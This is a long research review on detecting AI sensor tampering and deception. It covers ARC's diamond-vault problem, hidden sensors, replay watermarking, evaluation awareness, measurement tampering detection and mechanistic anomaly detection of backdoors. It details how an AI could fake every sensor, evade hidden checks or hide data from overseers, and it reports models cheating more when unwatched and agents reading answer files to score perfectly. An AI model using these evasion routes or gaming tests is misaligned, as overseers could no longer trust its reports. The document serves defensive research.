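Logical contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody knows the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this must share an error. On three sets of questions, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were false. The test could not detect most of the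 remaining shared errors, because a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one does not contradict itself.

Exact checks exist for problems with known answers, proofs that a computer can verify, and programs with a complete specification, but not for most of the advice, summaries and research that developers want AI judges to score. Measuring a panel's errors on arithmetic also reveals little about how much it favours answers with lists. Even with an exact check, guaranteeing a limit on the panel's error takes a lot of data. Afrin and Shihab's method for doing this gave no useful result with 80 pairs of answers, and they estimate that it would need about 100,000.

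A check can be exact and still test the wrong thing, as the faulty tests in Vaid's experiments did. A check must also be out of the optimizer's reach. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that AI agents scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks when they had access to files containing the expected answers, and 68.1% when they did not.

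## Hidden, random and later-added sensors

The agents that scored 100% on contract analysis could read the files with the expected answers. An owner might prevent this kind of leak with a held-out sensor that is kept secret and not used in the reward.

Suppose the vault has ten sensors. The owner secretly picks three of them at random and rewards the AI only for what the other seven show. The AI lets a thief take the diamond and fakes some of the ten, also at random. The hidden sensors miss the theft only if the AI has faked all three. There are 120 ways to choose three sensors out of ten, and 35 of them use only sensors from a given set of seven. If the AI fakes seven sensors, the hidden ones therefore miss the theft 29% of the time and detect it 71% of the time.

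| Number of fakes | Chance that a hidden sensor exposes the theft | Chance of at least one exposure in ten thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 53% | 99.95% |
| 9 | 30% | 97% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes the owner picks a new set of three sensors before each theft. Over repeated thefts, the owner soon catches an AI that leaves even one sensor alone, but never catches one that fakes all ten.

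The table leaves out alarms from the rewarded sensors. If an AI fakes only some of the ten sensors and the hidden ones miss the theft, every sensor it left untouched is a rewarded one. Those sensors show an empty vault, so the AI loses points. The owner must not train on alarms from the hidden sensors, because that could favour faking them too, just as the penalty for disagreement could favour complete faking.

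Secrecy is not always necessary. If the owner keeps the same three sensors out of the reward, an AI that cares only about its reward may learn which seven count and fake only those. The other three will then expose the faking every time, even if the AI knows where they are. Secrecy matters when the AI expects to face consequences for what a sensor outside the reward shows.

### Fooling a hidden sensor by accident

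The arithmetic assumes that the AI fakes sensors one at a time. In an online discussion of held-out sensors, one participant pointed out that a trick aimed at a visible camera may also fool a hidden one. For example, a screen placed some distance in front of two side-by-side cameras blocks both views. Another participant added that the problem gets worse with more visible sensors, because the easiest trick is then likely to be one that fools every sensor, such as using a counterfeit diamond.

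Adding visible cameras can make a hidden camera useless. Suppose that taping a photo to one camera takes a day and making a glass copy of the diamond takes five. With three visible cameras, the AI would tape up photos, which takes three days, and a hidden camera would show the empty pedestal. With seven visible cameras, the photos would take seven days, so the AI would make the glass copy instead. The copy would look like the diamond on every camera, including the hidden one, even if the AI didn't know the hidden camera existed.

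The same participant suggested that hidden sensors would work best if they recorded a kind of data that no rewarded sensor records and that takes separate work to fake. A hidden scale would meet this condition if all the rewarded sensors were cameras. Ordinary glass weighs about 30% less than diamond of the same size, and an AI rewarded only for the camera images has no reason to correct the weight of a glass fake. If the owner also rewards a visible scale, the AI has to match the diamond's weight, and the hidden scale will then show the right weight too. The owner therefore has to choose whether to use each kind of measurement for the reward or save it for a hidden check.

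A hidden sensor also helps only if the owner knows how its readings should relate to those of the other sensors when nobody has tampered. That relationship is easy to predict for two neighbouring cameras, whose pictures should match apart from a slight shift, but harder for a camera and a vibration sensor.

### Working out that a sensor exists

The Alignment Research Center considers held-out sensors as part of a method for training an AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. The AI predicts the readings of one set of sensors. Humans look at both that set and a second one before writing the answers that the AI trains on, in the hope that the second set sometimes reveals tampering that the first missed.

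ARC worries that the AI may learn to report what a human would believe instead of what is true. An AI that imagines a human who sees only the first set of sensors will get some answers wrong, and training will correct it. But the corrected AI may still imitate a human, now by predicting every sensor's reading and working out what a human would conclude from all of them. This may not take much more computation than before.

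The AI may also find the hidden sensors with little effort, by noticing them or by inferring their likely locations from the developers' past actions. Even if it only suspects there is a microphone, it can predict what the microphone would record and imagine a human listening to the recording.

A supporter of the idea replied in the comments that developers control the AI's data. If all the data predate a sensor's installation, the AI is unlikely to have learned a plan that accounts for that sensor. Developers could also remove records of their own actions. The counter-reply was that removing knowledge of a whole kind of sensor is much harder, because an AI can hardly know much about human civilization without knowing that people can build microphones. This is a problem for held-out sensors, which work best when they record a kind of data that the reward ignores, because developers can hide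 a sensor's location more easily than the possibility of that kind of sensor.

The supporter also suggested a way to remove the AI's incentive to fake hidden sensors. Developers would train a scoring program on both the ordinary and the hidden readings, and train it to rely on the hidden ones when the two conflict. While training the AI, they would give the program a fixed recording from an uneventful day instead of the live hidden readings, so nothing the AI did to the hidden sensor could change its score. The supporter called the scheme half-baked. It would not stop a glass copy from fooling a hidden camera by accident, but it does address an AI that learns to fake hidden sensors for reward.

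### Sensors that nobody has built

An owner who cannot hide real sensors might instead check the predicted readings of imaginary ones. In this proposal, developers install sensors at random places and train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description. They then describe many sensors that don't exist, and a human looks through the predicted readings for signs of tampering.

ARC objects that every sensor in the training data was real. If the model can infer which sensors exist, then when given a description of one that doesn't, it may predict what would happen if somebody typed that description into the dataset anyway. Its answer would describe a strange dataset rather than the vault. A model that instead assumed the sensor existed, despite strong evidence against it, might make equally strange predictions.

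Imaginary sensors may not help even if the model predicts their readings accurately. An AI that searches the vault and tampers with every sensor it finds would have tampered with the imaginary one too, so the model would correctly predict a false reading. ARC's extreme case is an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in the room and replace them with replicas. If someone broke an egg as a test, the machines would make the cracking sound and produce a yolk.

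The reply in the comments was to build the right behaviour into the training data. A camera first films the whole vault with no microphone in it. Engineers then install a microphone and record from it, and the model has to predict the recording from film that includes the earlier view without the microphone. A model that assumes a missing microphone would work normally will score best.

A similar trick deals with tampering. A robot arm disables a microphone, the engineers swap in an identical working one, and someone walks underneath. The engineers join the recordings as if they came from one microphone and mark where the tampering happened. The model learns to predict footsteps even after the arm appears to have broken the microphone.

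The counter-reply was that the model might learn to predict whatever process the engineers used to make the recordings. Asking what an ideal sensor would show then runs into the same problem as asking what is really in the vault. Also, the engineers can make such examples only for tampering they know how to carry out and repair, which excludes the tiny machines.

### Experiments after the fact

A developer can also wait until the AI has acted and then investigate. ARC considers asking a second AI to design an experiment that would correct the owner's mistaken view, for instance by guiding him to build an x-ray machine that shows the room is empty.

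The first AI may have tampered with the instruments that record the result, or with whatever carries out the experiment. The owner could use the same sensors and motors that the AI relies on, so that disabling them would cripple the AI too. But ARC points out that the AI may have built other tools or copies of itself by then. It could also hide information in the video data, so that the video looks innocent to people but is still useful to the AI.

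The second AI may be a problem too, because it can fake evidence of tampering. If it can do this in any vault, the evidence doesn't show whether the diamond is there. One possible remedy is to count steps, on the theory that exposing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking the evidence from scratch.

ARC gives an example in which this fails. Suppose an AI can spend 10*N* + 100 steps on tampering that takes *N* steps to undo.

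| *N* | Steps spent tampering | Steps needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| 150 | 1,600 | 150 |

By the same formula, tampering from scratch takes at least 100 steps, so an owner might raise the alarm whenever an experiment of fewer than 100 steps turns up something suspicious. This rule catches the AI that tampered for 200 steps. After 1,100 steps of tampering, the second AI needs as many steps to produce suspicious evidence in the tampered vault as in an honest one. After 1,600 steps, it needs more, so the tampered vault looks safer than the honest one.

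In this example, the owner could inspect the vault often. An AI with only 1,000 steps between inspections cannot get beyond *N* = 90, which the test still catches. But ARC made up the formula to show that the test can fail, so the formula can't be used to decide how often to inspect a real system.

Someone in the discussion proposed training part of the AI to look for experiments that a human understands and can carry out, but whose result the human would predict confidently but wrongly. If the AI can find one, it may be deceiving the human. But people are confidently wrong about many things that have nothing to do with deception. For example, they might expect nothing to happen when they mix 1,000 chemicals, while a capable AI might know of a mixture that starts to copy itself. Restricting the search to simple experiments would exclude the complicated imaging that might be needed to expose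 a good fake diamond.

The proposer doubted that any deception could go undetected in every experiment, since a belief about the world should make some difference to what people observe. But they accepted that the method does not distinguish an AI that has already deceived someone from one that could do so during the experiment. Training would also mean carrying out the AI's plans before anyone had checked them.

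Another participant asked whether people could keep adding sensors afterwards until they no longer had to worry about the AI fooling every sensor, provided the AI had not corrupted the people themselves. The reply was that this is close to what ARC wants. Someone must still make sure that real people are thinking the matter over, since cameras could show this even if it weren't happening.

Developers might also expose hidden tampering by interrupting it halfway, since it may begin with the same steps as tampering that anyone could see. ARC's counterexample is an AI that first computes a short code from its next 50,000 actions and installs a device that cuts the AI's power if its actions don't match the code. Changing one action then shuts the AI down without producing any visible tampering. ARC thinks a more realistic version would be a plan whose later steps depend delicately on the earlier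 ones.

### Random signals that old recordings lack

A thief can pass the consistency checks by replaying an old recording of every sensor, much as Stuxnet replayed pressure readings. Mo and Sinopoli (2009), in *Secure control against replay attacks*, compare this kind of attack to intruders replaying security videos. They propose disturbing the system at random and checking whether the readings respond.

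Suppose the vault's owner tosses a coin every second to decide whether a lamp is on. In yesterday's video, the lamp follows yesterday's tosses. The chance that these match today's for 20 seconds is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Factories do the same thing by adding a small random signal to the commands that control their machinery. Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, explain why ordinary detectors can need this signal. When a replay begins, the old readings differ from the controller's current estimate of the state. The controller adjusts its estimate to fit the readings, and in many systems the difference shrinks until the detector raises alarms no more often than it would with genuine readings. In other systems the difference grows, and the detector catches the replay without the added signal.

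For a system with one state variable and a sensor that reads it directly, the average squared residual, divided by its normal variance *s*², is 1 when the readings are honest. With a random signal of variance σ², a replay eventually raises it to

1 + 2b²σ² / (s²(1 − a²))

Here *b* is how far one unit of the signal moves the state, and *a* is the fraction of the conflict that remains after each time step. The factor of 2 appears because the recording lacks the current random signal and contains an old one. If *b* and *s* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and σ² is 0.3, the average rises from 1 to 1.8. The average of 100 genuine readings would exceed 1.4 less than 1% of the time, so the replay would be easy to detect.

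The signal raises the operating cost because it moves the machinery away from the best commands. Both this increase and the rise in the average are proportional to σ², so halving the variance halves both. Mo and Sinopoli show that an operator can achieve a chosen detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate by accepting either worse control or slower detection.

The method can also expose a sensor that makes up new readings. In *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems*, Satchidanandan and Kumar find that in a linear system with one input and one output, a malicious sensor that doesn't know the random signal cannot distort its readings significantly without being detected.

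This protection depends on keeping the signal secret. In *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro (2016) simulated attacks on a chemical plant. In the median run, the alarm was on for more than 90% of the attack when the attacker only replayed readings, but for about 20% when the attacker had learned the signal by listening to the plant's commands. Frequently changing the type of random signal made it harder to learn and improved detection.

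Most of the theory covers linear systems, and *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) notes that extending it to nonlinear ones is not straightforward. Cameras are particularly difficult because no simple equation gives the picture that should follow a command. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict a compressed description of the next images. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a person's moving arm.

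With the random signal, the detector flagged 29 of 30 replays after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the other run, it raised the alarm before the replay began. Without the signal, it detected none. When an alarm also stopped the robot, the number of replays in which it came within 3 centimetres of the person fell from 20 of 30 to zero. But the detector raised alarms in 6 of 30 runs with no attack. At that rate, if one run in a hundred contained a replay, only about one alarm in twenty would be real.

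Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot observe the random signal. An AI that runs the vault issues the commands itself, so the owner would have to add the signal somewhere the AI cannot control. Even then, if the AI has access to the live camera picture, it can watch the lamp and copy each change into the false picture.

*MoSign* (2026) describes a similar limit in a system that identifies virtual-reality users by a secret pattern in their movements. The pattern changes with time and with each session. The system rejected every recording from an earlier session or from outside a window of about ten seconds, but such a test cannot detect a live response relayed from the real user. In the vault, random signals rule out simple replays and force the AI to generate convincing false readings in real time. This is easier if the AI already has a good model of the room.

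### How often models recognize a test

How well language models can tell tests from real use gives some idea of how long a hidden check might stay secret. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test (413 did) or from real use (333 did). They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript from real use, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

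The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did best in its family. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, they treat the scores as an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, which assumes the models answered honestly. The real conversations they used came from public collections and may differ from what a company's own users write.

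A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal activity they could read. In every model, a simple measure of that activity separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the models took an honesty test, only 0.17% to 6.1% of their answers gave any sign that they knew they were being tested, and most of those signs were weak or ambiguous. An owner who reads only the answers could easily conclude that the test was still secret. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

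Recognizing a test matters most if it changes what a model does. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can tell when someone is evaluating them. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic looked in Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

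*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment from November 2026 on how telling a model it is being tested affects one kind of cheating. The researcher gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and sometimes added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the line included would have underestimated its cheating on the unlabelled task by a factor of about five.

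Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of attempts across a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, so its low rate on the traps may partly reflect how easy they were to recognize. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

These results are more discouraging for staged tests than for hidden sensors. A staged test has to imitate real work, and a model can notice flaws in the imitation. A hidden sensor monitors the real vault, so the AI has to find the sensor or infer its existence from what it knows about the owner. An AI that cannot tell whether it is being watched may act as though it always is, either by guarding the diamond or by faking all ten sensors.

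## Looking inside a predictor to tell real success from a consistent fake

If an AI fakes all ten of the vault's sensors well enough, researchers cannot tell from the readings alone whether the diamond is there. But faked readings agree because the AI made them match, while real ones agree because the same diamond produced them all. A model that predicts the readings may therefore compute them differently in the two cases. Researchers can look for this difference because they can record every number inside the model, even when they cannot check every sensor in the vault.

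Developers can't see where the diamond is, but a capable AI may have more information about such facts than they do, as Friedl and colleagues note. Developers would like a detector that reads the location from the model's internals. They can't train one in the ordinary way, because they have no labelled examples of tampering that fooled every sensor.

### Four datasets with withheld answers

Roger and colleagues ran the first experiments on this problem, which they call measurement tampering detection. They built four datasets, including the Python vault, and withheld the true answers from the detectors. Each dataset has a trusted set of easy cases, in which every measurement matches the truth, and an untrusted set of harder cases, in which some measurements may be false. The trusted set represents the early part of an AI's training, when it imitates people and overseers can still follow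 what it does.

The second dataset consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI that must earn a certain profit by a deadline. Each story ends once the AI has explained its plan. The three measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank, and following up the transactions. In one fake positive, the AI copies the bank's website, emails the auditor a new address for it, and prepares a different voice for each of its invented customers.

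The text-properties dataset is more contrived. Each case contains a passage and a list of rules for revising it, such as adding a rant if the passage is technical. The hidden fact is whether the last rule applies. The measurements check whether the revised passage contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film, which are the three things that rule would add. Other rules can add similar things, so the measurements can look good even when the last rule doesn't apply.

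In the function dataset, the measurements are test results and the hidden fact is whether a program is correct. For example, a program that should add two numbers but doubles the first one will pass tests of 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

| Dataset | Training cases | Trusted share | Fakes among untrusted cases where all measurements look good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | 25,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Stories | 3,825 | 11% | 45% |
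| Text properties | 5,313 | 25% | 9% |
| Functions | 113,560 | 10% | 11% |

Roger and colleagues score each detector by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random real positive above a random fake one. For comparison, they also train detectors on the true answers.

Every method starts from a language model that learns to predict each measurement separately, and whether all of them will look good. The models range from 350 million parameters for the vault to 7 billion for the text properties. They predicted well for the vault and the stories, with AUROCs of at least 0.91, but only moderately well for the other two datasets, at 0.75 to 0.84.

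### Learning from botched tampering

The most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on cases where the measurements disagree. Suppose the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of equal hardness, but nobody fakes the other two measurements. The hardness reading looks good and the others don't. An overseer can tell from the disagreement that something like tampering occurred, without knowing the truth about any case where the measurements agree. The vault's untrusted set contains about 3,000 programs with mixed readings.

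The researchers train a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model, to separate these mixed cases from the trusted ones, leaving out all other untrusted cases. They then apply it to cases in which every measurement looks good. If faking three measurements leaves the same kind of trace inside the model as faking one, the probe will give fake positives a different score from real ones.

Disagreement among redundant sensors supplies training examples for the probe as well as alarms. But rewarding agreement removes the partial fakes, which fool only some of the sensors, and the probe would then have little to learn from. Roger and colleagues expect this problem and suggest that people could stage partial tampering themselves, or that developers could train a model with a weaker penalty for inconsistency, in a setting where its tampering does less harm.

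On the vault, the probe scored 0.93. A similar method scored 0.91 by learning to tell trusted cases from untrusted ones, using only cases where every measurement looks good. The idea is that fake positives resemble the trusted cases even less than real positives do.

A developer using such a detector must also choose a cutoff without knowing the true answers. Roger and colleagues chose theirs by fitting two overlapping bell curves to the scores and treating the lower one as the fakes. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and the two methods let through 3.8% and 3.5%.

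The cutoff also rejects some real successes. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93, set to catch 95% of the fakes, would reject about a third of the real successes. In the vault's untrusted set, that detector would reduce the share of fakes among the accepted cases from one in five to about one in 55.

### Exclusion fine-tuning

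Exclusion fine-tuning tries to make the model's own prediction track the diamond. Suppose the model internally represents whether the diamond is there (D) and whether someone has faked each of the three measurements (T₁, T₂ and T₃). It could then predict that measurement *i* will look good if

D or Tᵢ

and that all three will look good if

D or (T₁ and T₂ and T₃)

The researchers want to remove the part in brackets, so that the "all good" output depends only on D. They continue to train the three separate predictions on every case, which should keep D and the signs of tampering represented in the model. But they train the "all good" output on only some of the cases:

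| Set | What happened | Measurements | Trains the "all good" output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Diamond safe | All good | Yes |
| Trusted | Diamond stolen | All bad | Yes |
| Untrusted | Diamond stolen, nothing faked | All bad | Yes |
| Untrusted | Diamond stolen, some measurements faked | Mixed | Yes |
| Untrusted | Diamond safe | All good | No |
| Untrusted | Diamond stolen, all measurements faked | All good | No |

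In the cases that remain, all three measurements look good only when the diamond is safe. The output can now predict correctly without the part in brackets, so the link from the signs of tampering to the output may weaken. After this training, the researchers use the output as a diamond detector.

Whether the method works depends on how the model does the calculation. If the model predicts each measurement and then checks whether all three look good, it needs the same steps for the remaining cases as for the excluded ones. None of those steps fade, so complete fakes still pass.

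Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the vault, but it may not have worked for the intended reason. The three separate predictions were supposed to keep D and the signs of tampering apart. When Roger and colleagues dropped those predictions from this stage of training, the score was 0.90, so they doubt that their explanation accounts for the result.

### How far the results go

Roger and colleagues describe the vault results inconsistently. They write in the text that four methods beat the simple baselines but that none comes close to a detector trained on the true answers, yet in their summary table they describe the same four as coming close. Either way, scores of about 0.9 show that a detector can learn a good deal about hidden tampering without any labelled examples of it. The detectors did about as well on tricks that the researchers had kept out of the training data.

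Results were weaker on the other datasets. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. On the text properties, the probe beat the baselines but did not match a detector trained on the true answers. On the functions, none of the new methods beat the simplest baselines. In these last two datasets, measurements often disagree even without tampering. For example, a program with an ordinary bug passes some tests and fails others, so cases where measurements disagree are poor examples for learning to detect tampering.

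More worryingly, the probe stopped working when the researchers added a note to each story saying whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering had occurred. The note was artificial, but a capable AI might well work out for itself what an auditor would notice. Training a whole model to detect the evidence worked much better than adding a probe to the model that predicted the measurements, and some versions of the whole model scored 0.90 to 0.95.

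The vault detectors may also rely on quirks of the dataset. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and other common words with random letters, the scores barely changed. This suggests that the models were mostly using patterns in how the researchers had assembled the programs, not their knowledge of Python. Real tampering may not contain such patterns.

Above all, nothing in the study was trying to evade detection. The researchers wrote the tampering themselves and kept the datasets fixed. They did not train an AI to tamper or reward one for getting past the detectors.

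### Why tampering might leave a trace

Roger and colleagues think that tampering should be easier to detect than most other facts an AI might represent that its overseers don't know. One reason is that failed tampering looks different from failed honest work. If an AI guards the diamond badly, a thief takes it and every sensor shows an empty vault, whereas if it fakes the cameras badly, one may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. A successful fake is therefore a plan that could have produced contradictory readings, and a model that predicts the result may represent that possibility. Probing for evidence of tampering tries to make use of that representation.

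However, some tampering may leave no evidence even when it fails, and the AI may not be the only one tampering. Suppose a thief attacks the cameras and the AI defends both the cameras and the diamond. The readings might have conflicted if the AI had defended them less well, so a detector could flag the AI for defending them successfully.

The other reason is that real readings agree with each other because of one cause and fake readings because of another. Roger and colleagues imagine a robot that understands only how the predictor works on trusted cases. It sees the calculation behind one measurement and has to guess the others. In a real positive, it recognizes the step that represents the diamond and infers that the other measurements will look good too. In a fake positive, the calculation is unfamiliar, so the robot can't tell what the others will show. This method works only if the predictor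 uses the same step for easy and hard cases, which it may not do.

One reviewer, who had used the datasets, doubted that developers could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want advanced AI to do. Roger and colleagues are more optimistic about tasks with concrete results that appear quickly. For example, an AI that runs a power station might hack the meters, or buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any. Developers can use instruments to check for both. But Roger and colleagues concede that measurements may not help with research whose value becomes clear only once someone has solved the whole problem. Even a perfect tampering detector would not detect that an AI was quietly doing such research badly.

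### Checking whether the usual explanation applies

The Alignment Research Center proposes a more general approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers collect many cases in which the diamond really stayed in the vault and find out why the model predicts a picture of a diamond in those cases. When the model predicts such a picture for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation applies.

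Normally, the picture stays the same because the cameras record light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief feeds false pictures to the cameras, they no longer record that light. If he swaps in a fake between two frames, the arrangement is not stable. Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would fail the check, because atoms normally stay in place by resisting small disturbances, and the swap is an enormous disturbance. Christiano, who proposed the idea, suggests that if the diamond keeps appearing for the normal reason, it is plausible to say that nobody has stolen it.

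Let *f* be a number that describes the model's prediction, such as how strongly it expects an intact diamond. For a new case *x*, the detector has to determine how much of

f(x) − E[f]

comes from the causes that normally make *f* vary, where E[f] is the average over the trusted cases. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. A vault with a new carpet might be an unusual input that the model handles in the usual way.

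Christiano suggests a small test using the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern that travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors each monitor one cell, and a glider that passes the first reaches the second 200 steps later. But two separate gliders can also hit the sensors 200 steps apart by coincidence. A detector trained only on single gliders would have to identify this coincidence from the internal workings of a model that predicts the sensor readings.

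One researcher who used to work on the method objects that harmless new events are also anomalous. If a thief attacks with tiny robots for the first time and the AI shoots them down with its own robots, the reason the diamond stays in the vault may count as new. A detector that flags this will raise false alarms whenever the world changes, and nobody has a working definition that separates these cases from tampering.

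A suggested repair is to predict what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its actions. Leaving out part of a tampering plan might fake one camera and not another, whereas the cameras would still agree if part of an honest plan were left out, even if the diamond were lost. A plan with 30 actions has about a billion subsets, so the developers would need an efficient way to search them. They might also miss an AI that hires someone else to do the tampering, since the hiring is a single action.

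### Numbers that pass a test for primes

The approach also assumes that an efficient method can tell the two kinds of explanation apart. Christiano, writing for ARC, uses the Fermat test for prime numbers to show how this assumption could fail. The test raises a whole number *a*, smaller than the number *n* being tested, to the power *n* and divides the result by *n*. If the remainder is *a*, *n* passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for some choice of *a*. For example, 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 15.

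A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A number passes for every *a* if it has no repeated prime factors and, for each prime factor *p*, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets this condition automatically because its only prime factor is itself. 561 meets it by coincidence, since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560.

In the analogy, passing the test stands for all the sensors showing a diamond, a prime stands for a real diamond, and a Carmichael number stands for successful tampering. In a random sample of numbers, nearly everything that passes is prime, so the test looks reliable. But suppose someone uses it to search for a prime above 100 that is divisible by 3. No such prime exists, so the search returns the Carmichael number 561. An AI that searches for plans whose predicted readings look good could similarly find one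 that tampers with the sensors, especially if the task is hard to do honestly.

A stronger test, the Rabin–Miller test, shows that 561 is not prime. If *n* is prime, the only positive whole numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n* are 1 and *n* − 1. But 67² is 4,489, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. The test finds 67 while calculating powers of 2. It is only slightly more complicated than the Fermat test, but mathematicians did not have it until the 1970s.

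Christiano worries that training could produce a predictor that resembles the Fermat test, with no automatic way to find the equivalent of the stronger test. The predictor would then not represent whether the diamond was real in any form a detector could extract. Rewarding honest answers would not help, because the model could not learn to give them. Understanding its calculations better would not help either if no efficient method could tell a real diamond from a fake one.

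He knows of no example in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no known efficient method can tell which one did. But he gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. The claim would have to hold for every possible circuit, and researchers can't search for counterexamples very well until they agree on what counts as a different mechanism. Even if the claim is false, detectors could still work on many real models.

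If it is false, developers will need to use some other feature of tampering. Christiano suggests making the sensors harder to fool and checking whether the AI understands its situation well enough to represent the tampering at all. For instance, developers could monitor how hard it is to train the AI to answer questions about the world correctly, and treat a sudden increase as a warning.

### Results from language models

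The AI research group EleutherAI tested anomaly detectors on models it had trained to answer as accurately as they could when a prompt mentioned Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned Bob. The detectors were trained only on easy Alice questions, then had to distinguish Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions. An early version scored an average of 0.95, but a detector could do well just by identifying the name. The researchers therefore replaced Alice and Bob with larger groups of names and tested the detectors on names that were not in their training data.

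One of the main detectors measures how far the model's internal activity *z* is from its average μ on the trusted cases:

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Σ describes how the activity normally varies, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the activity usually varies little. With the new names, this detector averaged 0.87 on Mistral 7B. Another method reached 0.94 by also using the unlabelled test questions.

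The results were much worse on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the best score any detector reached on four of the tasks, as reported in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025).

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a city's population | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Judging the sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |
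| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both models had learned Bob's habits on all four tasks, so there was something to detect even where the scores were low. The table also overstates how useful the detectors would be in practice, because a developer without the true answers could not know which one to pick. Llama was the more capable model, and Johnston and colleagues ask whether further training on text makes anomalies harder to find, though two models are too few to tell. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that EleutherAI's methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

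Using several detectors did not solve the problem. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on internal activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between their scores, because they all relied on the same information. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the model affected its answer correlated less closely with these (0.60), but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

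### Detectors that face an opponent

Newer methods do better. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes many small random changes to a model's parameters and records how each change affects its outputs. If the model uses a different mechanism for a new case than for the trusted cases, the effects on the new case should correlate less closely with the effects on the trusted ones.

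The researchers tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. One language model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, while four detectors based on internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. On another model, whose training had disguised the backdoor from such detectors, the older detectors scored between 0.37 and 0.91 and the new method scored 1.00.

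Image classifiers are a closer match to the vault, because a backdoor can make them give an ordinary answer for the wrong reason, such as answering "airplane" because the image contains a checkerboard pattern. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the new method scored an average of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative and 0.5 for doing nothing. In those tests, 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. When only 0.1% did, the new method scored 0.63 and the best alternative 0.59.

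Keenan and colleagues note that their method takes more computing than the older detectors and needs examples in which developers trust the model's reasons as well as its answers. They suggest using a detector that takes little computing to pick out suspicious cases, then checking those cases with their method. Their largest language model had 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the biggest systems.

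The disguised model does test detection under optimization, but it was trained to evade only the older detectors, not the new one. The Alignment Research Center had proposed a harder contest, in which the defender commits to a detection method and the attacker then designs a backdoor to beat it. Christiano said he would become meaningfully more confident about distinguishing mechanisms if defenders reliably won. Keenan and colleagues did not test their own method this way.

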